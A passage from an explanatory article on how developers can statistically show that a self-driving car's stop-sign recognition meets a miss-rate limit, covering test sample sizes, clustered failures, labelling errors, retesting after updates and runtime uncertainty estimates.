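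Suppose a car passes *n* stop signs without missing any, and each encounter is independent. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A limit of one missed sign in 100,000 therefore requires 300,000 encounters without a miss. At ten stop signs an hour, that is 30,000 hours of driving, or 60 days for 50 cars that each drive ten hours a day. (Pai's sample of 26,393 images was much smaller because it only had to check a per-frame miss rate near 10%.)

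If the test plan allows for one miss, the car needs about 474,000 encounters. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a failed test until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high. The car also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A car that misses an average of one sign in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of encountering 300,000 signs without a miss, while one that misses an average of one in a million has a 74% chance.

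An overall result can hide poor performance on rare signs. If one stop sign in 500 is a temporary sign at roadworks, 300,000 encounters include only 600 temporary signs. Even if the car misses none of them, the upper bound on their miss rate is 3/600, or one in 200. The car could therefore meet its overall limit and still be dangerous to road workers. A developer can set a separate limit for temporary signs and test it by putting up many of them on a test track, but then has to show that the track resembles real roadworks.

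Failures that cluster at particular signs weaken the evidence further. If the 300,000 encounters come from passing 1,000 signs 300 times each, and the car either always or never misses a given sign, the test has only 1,000 independent results and the upper bound rises to one in 333. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results at the same sign would make the evidence equivalent to about 9,700 independent encounters, by the usual correction for clustered samples, and the bound would be about one in 3,200. Driving past more signs, on different days and in different weather, therefore gives stronger evidence than repeating the same route.

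The count also depends on knowing where the signs are. If both the car and the person labelling the video overlook a faded sign, the test records no miss. Labelling can also be inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Stop signs are easier to define than categories of web page, but a limit of one in 100,000 leaves little room for labelling errors. A road authority's inventory of signs could be used to check the labels independently.

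### After an update

Strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero when the developer changes the recognition model, because a new version may miss some signs that the old one recognised, even if it reads most signs better. Testing every monthly update on 300,000 new encounters would be slow, so the developer can run the new model on recordings from earlier drives. This works well for recognition as long as the cameras stay the same.

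But if the developers keep adjusting the model until it passes on those recordings, the recordings are no longer independent evidence. Some recordings must therefore be kept from the development team, and new ones added regularly. The developers also have to test the version that runs in the car. In the AMLAS example, the car's computer stores the model's internal values less precisely than the development computer, which could reduce accuracy. Recognition tests also can't cover changes elsewhere in the software, such as the update to its prediction software that Waymo blamed for its school-bus violations.

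Performance can also change without an update, as signs fade or a city introduces a new design. A fleet that passes 100,000 stop signs a day should miss about one a day if its true rate is at the limit. Ten misses in a day would be strong evidence that something had changed. But a car can't detect its own misses, so the developer has to find them by comparing the car's readings with maps, other cars' readings or video samples that people have checked. Paterson and colleagues say it is an open question how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and test evidence valid throughout a system's life.

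### Estimating uncertainty while driving

A miss rate describes average performance, but the car also needs an estimate of how reliable each sign reading is. The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE has developed *uncertainty wrappers* to provide this estimate. A wrapper is separate software that estimates the chance that a model's current output is wrong, without relying on the model's own confidence score.

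*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty. The first is the model's fit, or the errors it makes even in suitable conditions, which engineers measure in ordinary tests. The second is the quality of the input, which rain or darkness can reduce. The third is whether the car is within the model's intended scope. For sign recognition, the wrapper could check whether the car's GPS position is within the region the developers built the model for.

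The wrapper can assess input quality with a decision tree, which sorts images into groups through a series of simple tests. If the model misread 80 of 1,000 dark, rainy test images, the wrapper would give the next such image an error probability of about 8%. The groups have sharp boundaries, so a slight increase in rain could make the estimate jump from 2% to 8%. The 2022 study looks for ways to reduce such jumps.

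Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same sign. Combining the readings reduced errors, and the uncertainty estimates improved when the wrapper used information from the whole series. Multiplying the error probabilities of the separate images would be misleading because their errors are correlated.

The car then has to act on the estimate. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) treats the estimate as the probability of a particular failure, which other software can use to calculate the risk of an accident. A car might follow a speed limit reading with a 1% chance of error, but slow down and check the map if the chance were 30%.

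Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign experiment also included a simpler runtime monitor, which rejects images that produce unfamiliar patterns of activity in the network. The recogniser missed 7.9% of stop signs in the snowy images the monitor accepted, compared with 32.6% in all the snowy images. That is still more than twice the miss rate without snow. The car has to respond safely to the rejected images too, since some may show stop signs.

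Uncertainty estimates for individual readings can't help when the detector finds no sign, because there is no reading to assess. An estimate based on the whole image could still indicate that fog makes misses more likely, and the car could slow down. It would not indicate a higher risk on a clear day if the detector failed to recognise an unfamiliar stop sign.
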